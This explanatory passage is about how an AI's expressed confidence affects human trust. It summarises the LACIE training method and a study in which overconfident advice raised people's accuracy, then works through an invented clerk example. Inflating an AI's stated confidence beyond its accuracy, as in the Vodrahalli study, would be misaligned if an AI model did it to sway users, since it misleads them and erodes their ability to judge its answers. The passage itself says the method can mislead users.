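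Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained the whole manner of an answer, including its tone and level of detail. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model, the speaker, gives ten different answers to a trivia question.
2. A second model, the listener, decides whether to accept each answer. The researchers blank out the answer itself, so the listener has to go by the phrasing.
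3. The researchers compare each decision with the correct answer. The best outcomes are a right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong one that it rejects. Rejecting a right answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst of all.
4. They train the speaker to prefer phrasings that led to better outcomes.

This training method counts a convincing answer as a success only when it is correct, whereas ordinary preference training rewards even a wrong answer if people like it.

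Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then had five annotators accept or reject the trained and original models' answers to 100 trivia questions. The results cover only questions whose answers the annotators didn't already know.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |

People accepted far fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones, a better result than most of the interface changes produced. But the test used only five annotators and fewer than 80 answers from each model, so it could easily have missed a moderate drop in the number of right answers accepted. People may also have accepted fewer wrong answers partly because the trained model more often gave no answer. In a separate automatic test, it gave no answer to about 25% of questions, compared with under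 1% for the original model.

After training, the model hedged more when it was likely to be wrong, but it sometimes became more authoritative when it was right. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave "December" with 100% confidence and added "Duh". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues admit that users may find this annoying. But the example also shows that an authoritative style can be useful to users if the model reserves it for answers that are likely to be right.

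### When overconfident advice improved decisions

People don't always make the best decisions when an AI's confidence matches its accuracy. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people 32 two-option questions in one of four tasks, such as identifying the city in a photograph or detecting sarcasm. People marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw advice on the same slider and could then change their answer. The advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, which stood in for an AI's.

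In a first round, people changed their response only about half the time, although the advice was usually more accurate than they were. The researchers used these data to predict how people would react to different levels of confidence. They then raised the advice's stated confidence in the way they predicted would lead to the best decisions, but kept the recommended answers the same.

Participants' final accuracy was higher with overconfident advice than with well-calibrated advice. Among British participants, the difference was 8.5 points when they dated paintings and 1.7 points when they identified cities. Results from the United States were similar, and the improvement across both countries was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

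The extra confidence helped because people were giving too little weight to advice that was more accurate than their own judgment. On the painting task, people working alone were right 64% of the time and the advice was right 90% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. Zonca and colleagues' participants also gave advice too little weight. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test advice that was less accurate than the person receiving it, and their participants had only their own judgment to fall back on, whereas the clerk can look up the rule.

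The experiment also couldn't show whether the benefit would last. Participants knew the advice's overall accuracy but never found out which answers were wrong, and Vodrahalli and colleagues say they did not study how people adapt over time. With feedback, people may learn to discount inflated percentages, as Li and Steyvers' participants did within 50 answers. The developer could respond by inflating the percentages further, but this would make them less and less informative. Vodrahalli and colleagues say the method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use.

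### Would honest wording speed up learning or make it less necessary?

It could do both, and it could also slow one kind of learning. Suppose the clerk gets 100 answers about cross-border staff over the years, and 33 are wrong. If the assistant always sounds sure and she notices half the errors, she finds 16 or 17.

Now suppose the assistant hedges on 24 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones. This invented assistant is slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the model that Damani and colleagues trained. If the clerk looks up every hedged answer and still notices half of the errors in the rest, she finds 28 or 29 of the 33 errors.

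| | Always sure | Hedges when less sure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all errors she finds | 50% | 86% |
| Error rate in answers that sound sure | 33% | 15% |
| Error rate she perceives in those answers | 17% | 8% |
| Average wait for the first error she notices in an answer that sounds sure, at one question a week | 6 weeks | 22 weeks |

When an assistant hedges most of its doubtful answers, a user has less to learn about where it fails. She also learns it faster, because checking the hedged answers reveals more errors. But she learns more slowly how far to trust an answer without a hedge, because those answers are wrong less often and give her fewer errors to learn from.

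This example works only if she checks the hedged answers, as Sah and colleagues' participants tended to do with hesitant advisors, and if the assistant hedges selectively. Hedging every answer would be as uninformative as constant certainty.

The LACIE test can't show whether users would learn this way, because it counted how many answers people accepted but didn't track how that changed over time. The best indirect evidence comes from Li and colleagues' experiment with city photographs, where people benefited when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, without first having to learn to adjust for it.

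Retraining would also make some of existing users' knowledge outdated. A clerk who has spent months learning to discount the word "definitely" would go on discounting it after an update had made the assistant's use of it reliable. She would have to learn again how often the assistant is right, and its answers might look much the same as before.
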